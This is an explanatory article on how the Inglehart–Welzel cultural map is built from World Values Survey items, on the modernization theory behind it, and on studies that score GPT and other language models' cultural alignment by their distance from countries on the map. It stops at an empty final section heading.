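# Modernization theory in the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map and in AI cultural alignment scores

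## The survey, the ten questions and the two axes

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map plots the world's countries by the values their people hold. Each country is a point, positioned by a national sample's answers to ten survey questions. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the map to study how societies change as they grow richer.

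Researchers now also use it to score AI systems. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five versions of OpenAI's GPT on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried the same with twelve models from several parts of the world, and Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, with Google's PaLM. In this kind of work a model's position tells the reader whose values its answers resemble, and its distance from a country becomes a score. Such a score can mean no more than the two axes mean, so it helps to know exactly where the coordinates come from. (The arithmetic is simpler than the finished map suggests.)

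### The surveys behind the map

The answers come from two survey programmes. The older is the European Values Study, which Jan Kerkhofs launched in 1981, as his colleague Inglehart recalls in *Modernisation, Cultural Change and the Persistence of Traditional Values*. The World Values Survey (WVS) does similar work across the rest of the world. Both run in waves, which are rounds of fieldwork that each last several years. In each participating country, interviewers put a long standard questionnaire to a representative sample of adults. The subjects of the seventh wave include gender, family, religion, poverty, health, security, tolerance and trust, according to the catalogue record of the IHSN, an international network for household surveys.

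The two questionnaires share many questions, so analysts can combine the answers into one dataset, the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS). When the WVS released its seventh wave in July 2020, the IVS covered 117 countries or territories and more than 638,000 respondents, according to *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020). Anyone can download the data, which is one reason it is so widely used outside political science. The University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps that show how national cultures* mentions work in economics, education and health, and notes that an eighth wave is under way.

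Tao and colleagues followed the usual practice of drawing the current map from only the last three survey waves, which ran from 2005 to 2022. Their data covered 95 countries from the WVS and 47 from the European study. Thirty countries were in both, so the total was 112 countries, with 393,536 respondents.

### Ten questions, five for each axis

The questionnaire has several hundred items, and the map uses ten. The University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*, a memo on choosing survey variables for the International Futures forecasting model, explains that each axis correlates with a large number of attitudes, but five indicators are enough to reproduce it and a short list is easier to handle. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* sorts the ten items in the same way as the table below. The last column comes from the Denver memo and gives the strength of the correlation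 between each item and its axis across 65 societies surveyed in 1990 and 1996. A correlation of 1 would mean that the item and the axis rank and space the countries identically, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

| Item | What the interviewer asks | Answer that moves a country up or to the right | Correlation with the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional vs secular-rational (vertical)** | | | |
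| Importance of God | How important is God in your life, from 1 to 10? | Not at all important | 0.91 |
| Autonomy index | Which qualities should children learn at home? | Independence and determination, rather than obedience and religious faith | 0.88 |
| Abortion | Is it justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always)? | Always | 0.78 |
| National pride | How proud are you of your nationality, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all)? | Not at all proud | 0.78 |
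| Respect for authority | Would greater respect for authority be good, bad, or don't you mind? | Bad | 0.72 |
| **Survival vs self-expression (horizontal)** | | | |
| Post-materialism index | Which two of four national aims matter most? | More say for the people, and free speech | 0.86 |
| Happiness | How happy are you, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all)? | Very happy | 0.81 |
| Homosexuality | Is it justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always)? | Always | 0.78 |
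| Petition signing | Have you signed a petition, might you, or would you never? | Have signed | 0.77 |
| Trust | Can you trust most people, or must you be careful? | Most people can be trusted | 0.56 |

Two of the ten questions are indexes that combine more than one choice. For the autonomy index, respondents choose up to five qualities from a list, but only four count toward the score. Under the memo's coding, someone who chooses obedience and religious faith but neither independence nor determination scores −2, and someone with the opposite choices scores +2. For the post-materialism index, respondents choose a first and a second priority from four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting free speech. Inglehart calls the first two materialist and the last two post-materialist. Two materialist choices score 1, one of each scores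 2, and two post-materialist choices score 3.

The ten items are meant to represent wider sets of attitudes. In Inglehart and Welzel (2005), *Exploring the Unknown*, the traditional end of the vertical axis also includes deference to parents, absolute moral standards and the rejection of divorce, euthanasia and suicide. The survival end of the horizontal axis includes poor self-reported health, intolerance of foreigners and a belief that hard work matters more than imagination in a child's upbringing. In the Denver memo, the two strongest correlates of survival values are dissatisfaction with the household's finances (0.89) and the opinion that men make better political leaders than women (0.88), neither of which is among the ten items.

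This wider reach also explains how the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) can describe the horizontal axis as measuring how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives, even though none of the five horizontal items mentions kin. In the memo, survival values are associated with the beliefs that one must always love and respect one's parents, whatever they do (0.64), and that a woman needs children to be fulfilled (0.78).

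### From answers to coordinates

Tao and colleagues set out the calculation in full, following the procedure on the WVS website.

**Standardize.** The ten items have different scales. A gap of one point means a lot on the two-point trust question and little on the ten-point question about God. So the analyst takes each answer, subtracts the average answer to that question, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers typically scatter around the average:

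$$z = \frac{\text{answer} - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

After this step, a value of +1 on any item means one standard deviation above average. The analysis also uses survey weights so that a sample with too many graduates, for example, does not distort its country's result.

The ten standardized answers are reduced to two components, each a weighted sum of all ten. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard method for choosing the weights. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across respondents, given a fixed overall size for the weights. The second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. The method works well when answers are correlated. If people who think God is important also tend to reject abortion and take great pride in their nation, one number can replace those three answers with little loss of information.

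A *loading* is the correlation between an item and a component. Its square is the share of the item's variance (a measure of spread, equal to the squared standard deviation) that the component accounts for. A loading of 0.8 means that the component accounts for 64 percent of the item's variance, and a loading of 0.3 means 9 percent. The sum of the squared loadings of all ten items on both components, divided by ten, is the share of the total variance that the two components account for together.

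After PCA, analysts rotate the two axes to make them easier to name. The two components define a plane on which every respondent has a position, and any pair of perpendicular axes through the same centre describes those positions equally well, just as one can turn the grid on a city plan without moving a house. Suppose one item has loadings of 0.5 and 0.5 on the two components, and another has 0.5 and −0.5. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the first item load 0.71 on one axis and 0 on the other, while the second item does the reverse, apart from a possible change of sign. The map uses *varimax* rotation, which chooses the angle that makes the squared loadings on each axis as uneven as possible, so that each item belongs mostly to one axis. The two axes together explain exactly as much variance as before, but rotation changes what one would call them, as a later section discusses.

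**Average and rescale.** Every respondent now has two scores, PC1 for survival versus self-expression and PC2 for traditional versus secular-rational. Two fixed formulas, which the WVS supplies, convert them into map units:

$$x = 1.81 \cdot \text{PC1} + 0.38 \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot \text{PC2} - 0.01$$

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. Tao and colleagues rescaled before averaging, but the formulas are simple enough that the order makes no difference. When a country took part in several surveys, they averaged the respondents within each survey, then averaged the survey results. Five countries (Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) are missing from the map because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there, which leaves 107.

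The formulas stretch and shift the map without changing the order of countries on either axis. One unit becomes 1.81 map units on PC1 and 1.61 on PC2, so horizontal gaps count about 12 percent more than vertical ones in distances measured on the map.

Nguyen and Ahmad first averaged the answers within each of 88 countries, then ran the PCA on those 88 rows instead of on hundreds of thousands of individuals, and then applied the same two formulas. Their components summarize how countries differ rather than how people differ, and have a different spread before the formulas rescale them. A coordinate of 2 in their version therefore need not match a coordinate of 2 in the version based on individuals.

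### An invented country, worked through

The table uses invented averages and standard deviations for a fictional country, Karsenia. In the last column, a plus sign means "toward secular-rational" for the first five items and "toward self-expression" for the other five. Four items (God, happiness, petitions and trust) need their signs reversed to fit this rule, because a high number on them is the traditional or survival answer. In a real analysis, negative loadings reverse the signs.

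| Item | Average, all countries | Standard deviation | Karsenia's average | Standardized, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God (1–10) | 7.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | +0.50 |
| Autonomy index (−2 to +2) | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | +0.50 |
| Abortion (1–10) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | +0.50 |
| National pride (1–4) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.25 |
| Respect for authority (1–3) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | +0.25 |
| Post-materialism index (1–3) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.50 |
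| Happiness (1–4) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.25 |
| Homosexuality (1–10) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −0.25 |
| Petition signing (1–3) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | −0.25 |
| Trust (1–2) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.9 | −0.25 |

Karsenians are less religious than average and more accepting of abortion. They are also a little less happy and less trusting, and they care more about order and prices than about free speech.

To turn the last column into scores one needs loadings. Real loadings differ from item to item, and most items also load slightly on the "wrong" axis. For simplicity, suppose that every item loads 0.625 on its own axis and zero on the other. (This figure is not arbitrary. Ten squared loadings of 0.39 add up to 3.9, or 39 percent of the variance in ten items, which is the share that Tao and colleagues found for the real data.) The score on a component is then the sum of each loading times its standardized answer,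 divided by the sum of the squared loadings:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{\sum 0.625 \cdot z}{5 \cdot 0.625^2} = 1.6 \times (\text{average of the five } z)$$

The five vertical items average +0.40, so PC2 is 0.64. The five horizontal items average −0.30, so PC1 is −0.48. The formulas give

$$x = 1.81 \cdot (-0.48) + 0.38 = -0.49 \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot 0.64 - 0.01 = 1.02$$

Karsenia therefore lies in the upper left of the map, fairly secular and somewhat survival-oriented.

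The example also shows roughly how much one question matters. If Karsenia's average on abortion rose by one standard deviation, from 5 to 8, and the other nine answers stayed the same, the country would move up by about half a map unit. A one-standard-deviation shift on trust would move it right by slightly more than half a unit.

### What the finished map looks like

The map's best-known feature is its borders around groups of countries, called culture zones. The World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* has eight: Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe, the English-speaking countries, Latin America, the Confucian countries, West and South Asia, and an African-Islamic zone. Analysts assign countries to zones by religious and historical heritage, not from the PCA, while a country's position on the map depends only on the ten answers. It is therefore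 a finding that countries in the same zone mostly lie near one another, though on some maps the borders have to bend a good deal to keep a zone in one piece.

Five countries serve to fix the corners:

- Sweden, in Protestant Europe, is near the upper right, high on both axes.
- Japan, in the Confucian zone, is near the top, as secular as almost anywhere, but well to the left of Sweden.
- The United States is far to the right and only about halfway up. Its people are more traditional than those of most countries as rich.
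- Russia, in the Orthodox zone, is left of centre and above the middle. Inglehart and Welzel, in *Exploring the Unknown*, connect this combination of secular and survival values with decades of communist rule.
- Jordan, in the African-Islamic zone, is in the lower left, traditional and survival-oriented.

The diagonal from Jordan to Sweden also runs roughly from poorer to richer countries, and modernization theory, which underlies the map, offers an explanation.

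Countries can be far apart on the map. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) report that the share of people who call God very important in their lives ranges from 98 percent in the most traditional countries to 3 percent in the most secular. But a country's point is only an average. Although Italy was at the centre of their map for 2005–2007, they note that an individual Italian can fall anywhere on it.

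The two axes are usually said to capture about 70 percent of the variance between countries' average answers to the ten items. The correlations in the Denver memo make this figure plausible, because their squares add up to 6.2 out of 10, or 62 percent, before counting what each item shares with the other axis. For a broader set of more than twenty variables, *Exploring the Unknown* gives a lower figure, "over half" of the variance between countries.

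The 39 percent reported by Tao and colleagues is consistent with this, because they measured variance between individuals. Two Swedes can disagree about abortion, trust or petitions for personal reasons, and two components cannot reproduce most of that variation. Averaging over a thousand or more Swedes cancels much of it and leaves a more orderly pattern. The 70 percent therefore describes how well the map sorts countries, not how accurately two coordinates describe a person or any other single respondent.

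*Cultural alignment* is how closely a language model's answers match those of a given population. Researchers usually measure it on the map by applying the same calculation to the model's ten answers and taking the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's, $\sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$. A shorter distance means closer alignment.

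## The case for reading the map as a path of development

Modernization theory is the claim that economic development changes a society's values in a broadly predictable direction. If Inglehart and his co-authors are right, a country's place on the map also shows roughly how far development has gone there, and countries tend to move along the diagonal from Jordan to Sweden as they develop. Their case began with a question about four national aims that interviewers asked people in six West European countries in 1970.

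### Scarcity and upbringing

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), Inglehart began from the idea that people attend most to their most pressing unmet need. A man lost in the desert thinks about water until he has enough, then about food, and once he has eaten he may begin to save. Inglehart drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who ranked human needs from bodily survival and safety up to belonging and intellectual and aesthetic satisfaction. Inglehart also assumed that people tend to keep the priorities they formed when young. His example is a miser who grew up poor and keeps hoarding long after becoming rich.

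Together, the two assumptions implied that West Europeans would differ by age, because the old had lived through war and scarcity in their youth, while the youngest adults had known only the post-war boom. Respondents answered the question still used for the post-materialism index, though Inglehart then called the materialist pair of aims "acquisitive" and the post-materialist pair "post-bourgeois". More respondents chose the acquisitive pair in every country surveyed, by 30 percent to 17 in the Netherlands and by 36 to 8 in Britain. Among people aged 65 or older, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1, but among those under 25, post-materialists were slightly ahead.

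He also expected the change to disrupt party politics, since people who take prosperity for granted have less reason to vote on economic grounds. In the French elections after the revolt of May 1968, for example, the working class shifted on balance toward the Gaullists, whom many saw as guarantors of order, while younger members of the salaried middle class shifted to the left.

Inglehart (2008) explains the two assumptions, by then called the *scarcity hypothesis* and the *socialization hypothesis*, in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*. According to the scarcity hypothesis, nearly everyone wants freedom and autonomy, but people put urgent needs first, so long prosperity spreads post-materialist priorities and lasting decline makes them less common. According to the socialization hypothesis, people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions of their youth and change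 little afterwards. A society's values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones, and the political effects of a boom appear only fifteen or twenty years after it starts. Inglehart also stresses that the cause is people's *sense* of security, which depends on the welfare state and the general mood as well as on income.

A single survey cannot rule out the alternative explanation that people become more materialist as they age. So Inglehart pooled surveys from the same six countries between 1970 and 2006 and followed each birth cohort, a group of people born in the same span of years. Bad economic times, especially inflation, pushed every cohort toward materialism. Inflation's effect is unsurprising, since fighting rising prices is one of the four aims. The cohorts then moved back, and most ended slightly more post-materialist than they had begun. Meanwhile, the oldest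 cohorts died out. In the early 1970s materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one across the six countries, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead. In the United States, a three-to-one lead for materialists became a two-to-one lead for post-materialists.

This is good evidence against the ageing explanation. It is weaker evidence that security was the cause, because the young Europeans of 1970 also differed from their grandparents in other ways, such as schooling. In Britain, 47 percent of people aged 16 to 24 had gone beyond primary school, compared with 13 percent of those over 65. Later data give Inglehart's security explanation some support. The cohorts born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than those just before them, and possibly slightly less, although their schooling was hardly worse. He attributes this to stagnant real incomes for most people, welfare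 cuts and youth unemployment. One would expect this pattern if security matters, though he offered the explanation after seeing the result.

### First up, then to the right

Post-materialism is one of the five items on the horizontal axis. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) place it in a longer sequence in which each axis corresponds to its own stage of economic development.

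The first stage is industrialization, which moves a society from traditional to secular-rational values. Farmers depend on sun, rain and pests they cannot control, and worship gives them a feeling of influence over their fate. Factory workers work indoors, under electric light, with machines that people built, and antibiotics turn disease into a technical problem. Inglehart and Welzel argue that as control over nature grows, people need less reassurance from a higher power, and religion becomes less central to their lives.

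At this stage, the justification for authority becomes secular rather than religious, but authority does not weaken. Mass production requires discipline, and the secular ideologies of the industrial age, including fascism and communism, could be as dogmatic as any church. Inglehart and Welzel call this change in justification the *secularization of authority*.

The second stage, the rise of the knowledge economy, moves a society from survival to self-expression values. Most people now work with other people, symbols and information instead of on an assembly line. Their jobs call for independent judgement, and they come to expect the same freedom elsewhere in their lives. They become more willing to question any authority, religious or secular, that limits their choices, a change known as the *emancipation from authority*.

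*Existential security*, the feeling that one can take survival for granted, underlies both stages. Inglehart and Welzel point out that life expectancy in the United States rose from 49 in 1900, when the country was the world's richest, to 78 a century later. In their view, growing up where the average income is $300 a year instead of $30,000 affects daily life more directly than growing up without free elections.

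Security alone, however, would push a society up and to the right at the same time. Inglehart and Welzel use changes in how people live and work to explain why the upward movement dominates first and the rightward movement later. Industrial workers are safer from hunger than peasants but still live under tight discipline, so their values become secular quickly and self-expressive slowly. In the knowledge economy, people are less constrained because they have more money, a welfare state to fall back on, more education and information, and social ties they can choose and leave. Self-expression values then rise fast while secularization slows. The expected path therefore starts in the lower left of the map, climbs, and bends to the right. A country that moves in a straight diagonal line would fit the general idea of development but not this account of its stages.

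Some evidence for the mechanism comes from comparing generations in rich and poor countries. Inglehart and Welzel find large differences between young and old in rich post-industrial societies, where younger people are generally more secular and self-expressive. They find none in poor countries with little growth over five decades. Inglehart adds that in agrarian societies the young are at least as religious as the old. If people became more religious with age, the gap should appear there too.

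Global media are another possible cause, since television and the internet carry Western ideas almost everywhere. Inglehart and Welzel reply that the same change should then appear in every society with access to these media. It did not appear in the Soviet successor states, which were part of the same communications network but where living standards had collapsed.

### From human development to human empowerment

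Inglehart and Welzel, building on Welzel's earlier work, describe the larger process as *human development*. Economic development gives people the means to act on their own choices, self-expression values make them want to, and democratic rights entitle them to. Each part encourages the next. They argue that values shape democratic institutions more than institutions shape values, a disputed claim discussed in a later section. They also expect the sequence to work in reverse, with threats to survival strengthening survival values, which favour authoritarian government.

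Welzel's later theory of *human empowerment* keeps the three parts but replaces self-expression values with emancipative values, which he measures with twelve items on autonomy, choice, equality and voice. It also explains the order of events more explicitly. Freedom is more useful to people who have the money, knowledge and connections to use it, so they come to value it more, and then demand it. Religion has no comparable role, and the vertical axis gets less attention. The chapters on democracy in the 2005 book already deal almost entirely with self-expression values.

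### What wealth does not erase

Karl Marx expected economic change to transform culture. Max Weber thought religious and cultural traditions had a lasting influence of their own. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) tested both ideas on three waves of the WVS, covering 65 societies and 75 percent of the world's population. They found support for both.

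Consistent with Marx, economic development went together with a shift from absolute norms toward values that were more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory. A country's Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still influenced its answers, as Weber's view suggests. The map's two dimensions were also stable across surveys. As Inglehart and Welzel report, the dimensions first appeared in data from 1990–1991, and Inglehart and Baker found them again in the 1995–1998 surveys, which included 23 countries missing from the first analysis. The table in the previous section shows how closely the ten questions correlate with these dimensions.

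Inglehart and Baker found that, within a country, members of different religions differ much less than countries differ from one another. The lasting influence of a Protestant past therefore cannot come mainly from Protestants holding different views from their Catholic neighbours. Inglehart and Baker conclude that differences rooted in religion, once established, become part of a national culture that schools and the mass media pass on to everyone. This would explain why the countries of Protestant Europe still resemble one another even though few of their people go to church.

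In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel use regressions to estimate how much of the difference between countries' scores reflects wealth and how much reflects heritage. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the scores from a few known facts about each country. The table shows the share of the differences between 64 countries that the models account for as facts are added one by one.

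| Facts in the model | Traditional vs secular-rational | Survival vs self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 14% | 60% |
| … plus share of workers in industry (vertical axis) or services (horizontal axis) | 45% | 61% |
| … plus years under communist rule | 63% | 74% |
| … plus cultural zone | 80% | 84% |
| Cultural zone alone | 59% | 52% |

The "cultural zone" is a constant for each group of countries, equal to the average amount by which those countries, in the first three waves, lay above or below the position predicted from their economies and communist past. The constant for the Confucian zone is +1.25 on the vertical axis, and the constants for Protestant Europe are a little over half a unit on both axes.

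Wealth clearly matters for the horizontal axis, but the vertical axis is a harder case because GDP explains little of it. The share of workers in industry, which should drive the first stage of the sequence, predicts the vertical axis well only until other variables enter the model. Its standardized weight (on a scale that makes different variables comparable) is 0.54 when GDP is the only other variable. The weight falls to 0.17 once communist rule enters the model and to 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, once cultural zones enter.

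This does not refute the first stage, because Communist governments both built factories and discouraged religion, and the two influences are hard to separate with a regression on 64 countries. But it does mean that much of the vertical axis's predictability comes from history. Inglehart and Welzel concede that the overlap makes any exact division arbitrary. In a related set of regressions, economic factors account for 20 to 33 percent of the vertical differences, and cultural heritage for 43 to 56 percent. On the horizontal axis, the ranges are so wide (26 to 76 percent for economics and 3 to 53 percent for heritage) that either could be the larger influence. They settle on values between these extremes and admit that this is very crude.

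### How the revised theory differs from the old one

Older versions of modernization theory had a poor reputation by the time Inglehart and his colleagues took it up. One version from the post-war United States held that traditional values and institutions kept poor countries poor, and that rich countries would help them acquire modern ones. Inglehart and Welzel recount that critics called this blaming the victim. In the 1970s many scholars preferred dependency theory, which held that rich countries kept poor ones poor. Growth in East Asia and democracy in Taiwan and South Korea then revived interest in modernization. Inglehart and Welzel defend the theory's central idea but drop much of what older versions claimed.

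They describe the changes as tendencies, not laws. A war, a political leader or a national tradition can move a country away from the position they would predict. Change also doesn't continue in one direction, and this bend in the path is their main correction to Marx and Weber, who knew only industrial society. Inglehart compares the Marxist picture to a train that passengers board in an agrarian society and leave at a fixed last stop. In his own version, the train has no last stop and can reverse, because economic collapse tends to bring survival values back.

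They also reject the expectation that religion would die out. Established churches lose authority in rich societies, but between 1981 and 2001 people there reported spending more time thinking about the meaning and purpose of life. Most rich countries can also become more secular without the world as a whole doing so. Inglehart notes that secular societies have so few children that more people now hold traditional religious beliefs than ever before.

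Cultural change is also *path-dependent*, meaning that a society's starting point continues to affect where it goes. Countries that move in the same direction at the same speed stay the same distance apart. Inglehart and Welzel find roughly this among post-industrial societies, whose cultural differences were as great in 2001 as in 1981.

Those who read the map as a path of development deny that modernization is Westernization. Inglehart and Baker describe an older view in which non-Western societies could modernize only by abandoning their own traditions. Inglehart counters this view with surveys in twelve Islamic countries, where large majorities considered democracy the best form of government but rejected much else that they associated with the West. This is a fair reply to the idea that a society must import modernization whole from abroad. It does not settle whether the values in the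 upper right of the map are distinctively Western, since a society could arrive there by its own route and still end up with values that resemble Sweden's.

### The United States

The United States does not fit any simple version of the theory. It was an early leader in both industry and the knowledge economy, yet it is only about halfway up the map. Inglehart and Welzel link this to colonial heritage, because English-speaking societies tend to be more traditional than others at their economic level. They add that the American public is even more religious than their model predicts.

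The model predicts a vertical score of −0.32 for the United States, close to the −0.53 found in the survey. But the constant for English-speaking countries lowers that prediction by about two-thirds of a unit. Without it, and with the other weights unchanged, the prediction would be around +0.3 and the error about four times as large. The same constant makes the prediction for Britain worse, lowering it to −0.67 when the observed score was +0.26. Without the constant, the British prediction would have been much closer.

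The constant shows that English-speaking countries have tended to be more traditional than expected, but it does not explain why. The British case suggests that "English-speaking heritage" may be a loose name for something more specifically American. Still, the American position supports one of the authors' qualifications, that modernization does not mean becoming like the United States. If it did, the richest countries would gather at the right-hand edge of the map, halfway up, but several of them, including Sweden, Denmark and Norway, are much higher.

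### Predicting countries before surveying them

A theory that allows for time lags, reversals and lasting legacies can explain almost any result after the fact. Inglehart and Welzel knew this, and in *Exploring the Unknown* they put the theory to its boldest test by trying to predict survey results from information from outside the surveys.

They used the four kinds of facts in the table above, with income measured five years before the survey. A communist past has a large effect in their formulas. Ten years of communist rule raise a country's predicted secular-rational score by 0.17 and lower its predicted self-expression score by about 0.18, which is why the model places Russia in the upper left.

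Inglehart and Welzel first applied the method to the 64 societies of the 1999–2001 wave. Twelve of these were new to the surveys. They were hard cases because six were predominantly Islamic and three were in sub-Saharan Africa, and there was little earlier data on either group. To estimate the Islamic constants, the researchers had even counted the Muslims of India and those of Nigeria as two separate countries.

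The average error was 0.36 on the vertical axis and 0.37 on the horizontal axis, on a map where each axis runs from about −2 to +2. The errors for the twelve new societies were no larger than for the rest. The comparison below covers those twelve.

| Way of predicting the twelve new societies | Average error per axis |
|---|---|
| Assume the midpoint of every answer scale | 1.43 |
| Assume the average position of all countries | 0.99 |
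| Inglehart and Welzel's model | 0.34 |

This is an impressive margin, although the two alternatives are weak. A harder test would have been predicting each country's position from the average for its cultural zone, without economic data. The model would probably have done better than that too, because it accounts for much more of the differences between countries than zones alone do.

Inglehart and Welzel illustrate the accuracy of their predictions with a circle of radius 0.36 around the predicted point, which covers about two percent of the map. This somewhat overstates the accuracy, because 0.36 is the average error on a single axis. The straight-line distance between the predicted and observed points, calculated from their table of countries, averages about 0.56, and a circle of that radius covers about six percent of the map. The largest misses were Sweden, which was more secular and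 more self-expressive than predicted, and Vietnam, Romania and Puerto Rico.

Vietnam also shows how much the predictions depend on the choice of zone. Inglehart and Welzel put it in South Asia and predicted a vertical score of −0.68, very close to the survey's −0.70. But Vietnam has a strong Confucian heritage too, and the Confucian constant would have given a prediction of about +0.9, one of the largest errors in the exercise.

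The test may also not have been fully blind. Inglehart and Welzel describe the model as based on the first three waves, but when discussing the regressions they refer to values measured in 1999–2001. If they fitted the weights to those later values, the predictions for the twelve new societies were based partly on those societies' own results. In the book, they call the results "postdictions" because they already had the data.

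The second half of the exercise is not open to this doubt. Before the 2005–2006 wave began, Inglehart and Welzel published their formulas and predicted positions for 122 societies, almost half of which they had never surveyed. For countries with earlier surveys, they mostly extended past results along a trend, so the riskier forecasts were those for the other countries. They expected Kuwait to be more secular than most Islamic societies because it is rich, and Cuba to be more secular than most of Latin America because of communist rule. They placed Hong Kong near Japan, Germany and Slovenia.

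They also forecast the share of people who would call religion very important in their lives and the share who would say that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Neither question is among the map's ten items. In a trial run on data they already had, the forecasts missed by an average of 10.5 and 10.3 percentage points. Random guesses missed by 31 and 32 points, and sampling error alone would produce a miss of 5 or 6 points.

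The trial on the 1999–2001 data supports the claim that a country's economy and history predict a good deal about its values, including values outside the ten questions. But the trial tests where countries are on the map, and modernization theory also explains how they got there. Most of the model's information describes lasting differences between countries, so it could place a country correctly in 2000 even if that country's values had not changed since 1981.

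## How language models are placed on the map

Researchers place a language model on the map by asking it the ten questions and treating its replies as those of one more respondent. Later studies have followed Tao and colleagues (2024), reusing their prompts, their calculation or both.

### Five GPT models and 107 countries

The study covered five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Each prompt gave the model a role ("You are an average human being responding to the following survey question"), followed by the question, its answer scale and an instruction to reply with only a number or an option. Small changes of wording can affect a model's answers, so the researchers wrote ten versions of the role, using phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen". They tested GPT-3 with only one version because OpenAI withdrew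 it before the others were ready. They set the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero so that a model would give nearly the same answer every time.

They then calculated a point for each set of answers as they would for a person, using the averages, standard deviations and loadings from the human data, and averaged the ten points. The model's answers do not affect the axes, so its point shows where a person who gave those answers would be. They measured bias as the straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's.

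A model's *default position* is its place on the map when the prompt names no country. All five models had default positions on the self-expression side. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 map units), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden (0.24). GPT-4 was not very close to any country, and the nearest was Australia (0.86).

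The models differed more on the vertical axis. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, and the other two as near the global average. Their description of GPT-4-turbo is hard to reconcile with the distances they report. It was only 0.21 from the Netherlands, so it can be at most 0.66 from GPT-4o.

The study lists the English prompts, the mix of texts in the training data and the values of a development team based in the United States as possible causes of the tilt toward self-expression. It also suggests that training on human feedback may have made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular. The study cannot separate these causes, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained the later models.

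Tao and colleagues justify using this map as the yardstick by pointing out that the WVS is the largest non-commercial academic survey of values, with representative samples from 120 countries and territories that hold over 90 percent of the world's population. Large studies have used the ten questions for two decades, and people's answers correlate with what they do outside the survey. The researchers compare their method with early work on bias in language technology, which found evidence of gender bias by measuring how close "man" was to "computer programmer" and "woman" to "homemaker". Distances on the map similarly give evidence of cultural bias.

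This is a good case for using the human data, since few other sources could supply comparable samples from so many countries. There is less argument for the two axes, and later work has often taken them as given. For example, the 2026 paper *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* calls them "validated" because similar structures have reappeared over time and in independent studies, but all of that evidence comes from people. Tao and colleagues warn that models may arrive at survey answers quite differently from humans, and that the answers may not predict how a model behaves in everyday use.

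The Economist has since tested 25 newer frontier models on the same two axes, as quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026).

### Telling the model where it comes from

*Cultural prompting* means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country. Tao and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the 107 countries, assigning the model a role such as an average human being born and living in Thailand. They recommend cultural prompting because it is free and works in any language, whereas retraining a model on local data is expensive.

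| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

When the prompt asked GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country instead of as an average human being, the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the results for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland were about as bad. There was little room for improvement in these four cases, but that does not explain an increase of more than two units. The distance to Taiwan also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, although it had more room to fall.

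The fall in the mean is also less impressive than it looks, because the default position is near the edge of the map. It is a poor guess for most countries, and almost any move toward the middle would reduce the average distance. A fairer baseline would give every country the world-average answers. If countries scatter around the centre in a roughly round cloud, with a standard deviation of 1 to 1.25 map units on each axis (a rough guess from the published map), this baseline would miss by 1.25 to 1.6 units on average, which is about as good as GPT-4o's 1.57. GPT-4o clearly has some information about Jordan, but the published averages don't show whether it can place countries in general better than a fixed guess at the centre.

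Distance can also mislead because it does not show which way a model moved. In *Prompt and Prejudice*, Rajesh (2026) tested eight models on eight countries and found that naming the country often shortened the distance, though very unevenly, and that a shorter distance did not always mean movement in the right direction. For example, a model might start three units to the right of a country and end up one unit to the right and two units above. Its distance would fall from 3 units to about 2.2, but its vertical position would be worse. Rajesh also used a person's name to hint at a culture, which influenced the answers less reliably than naming the country.

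### One respondent among averages

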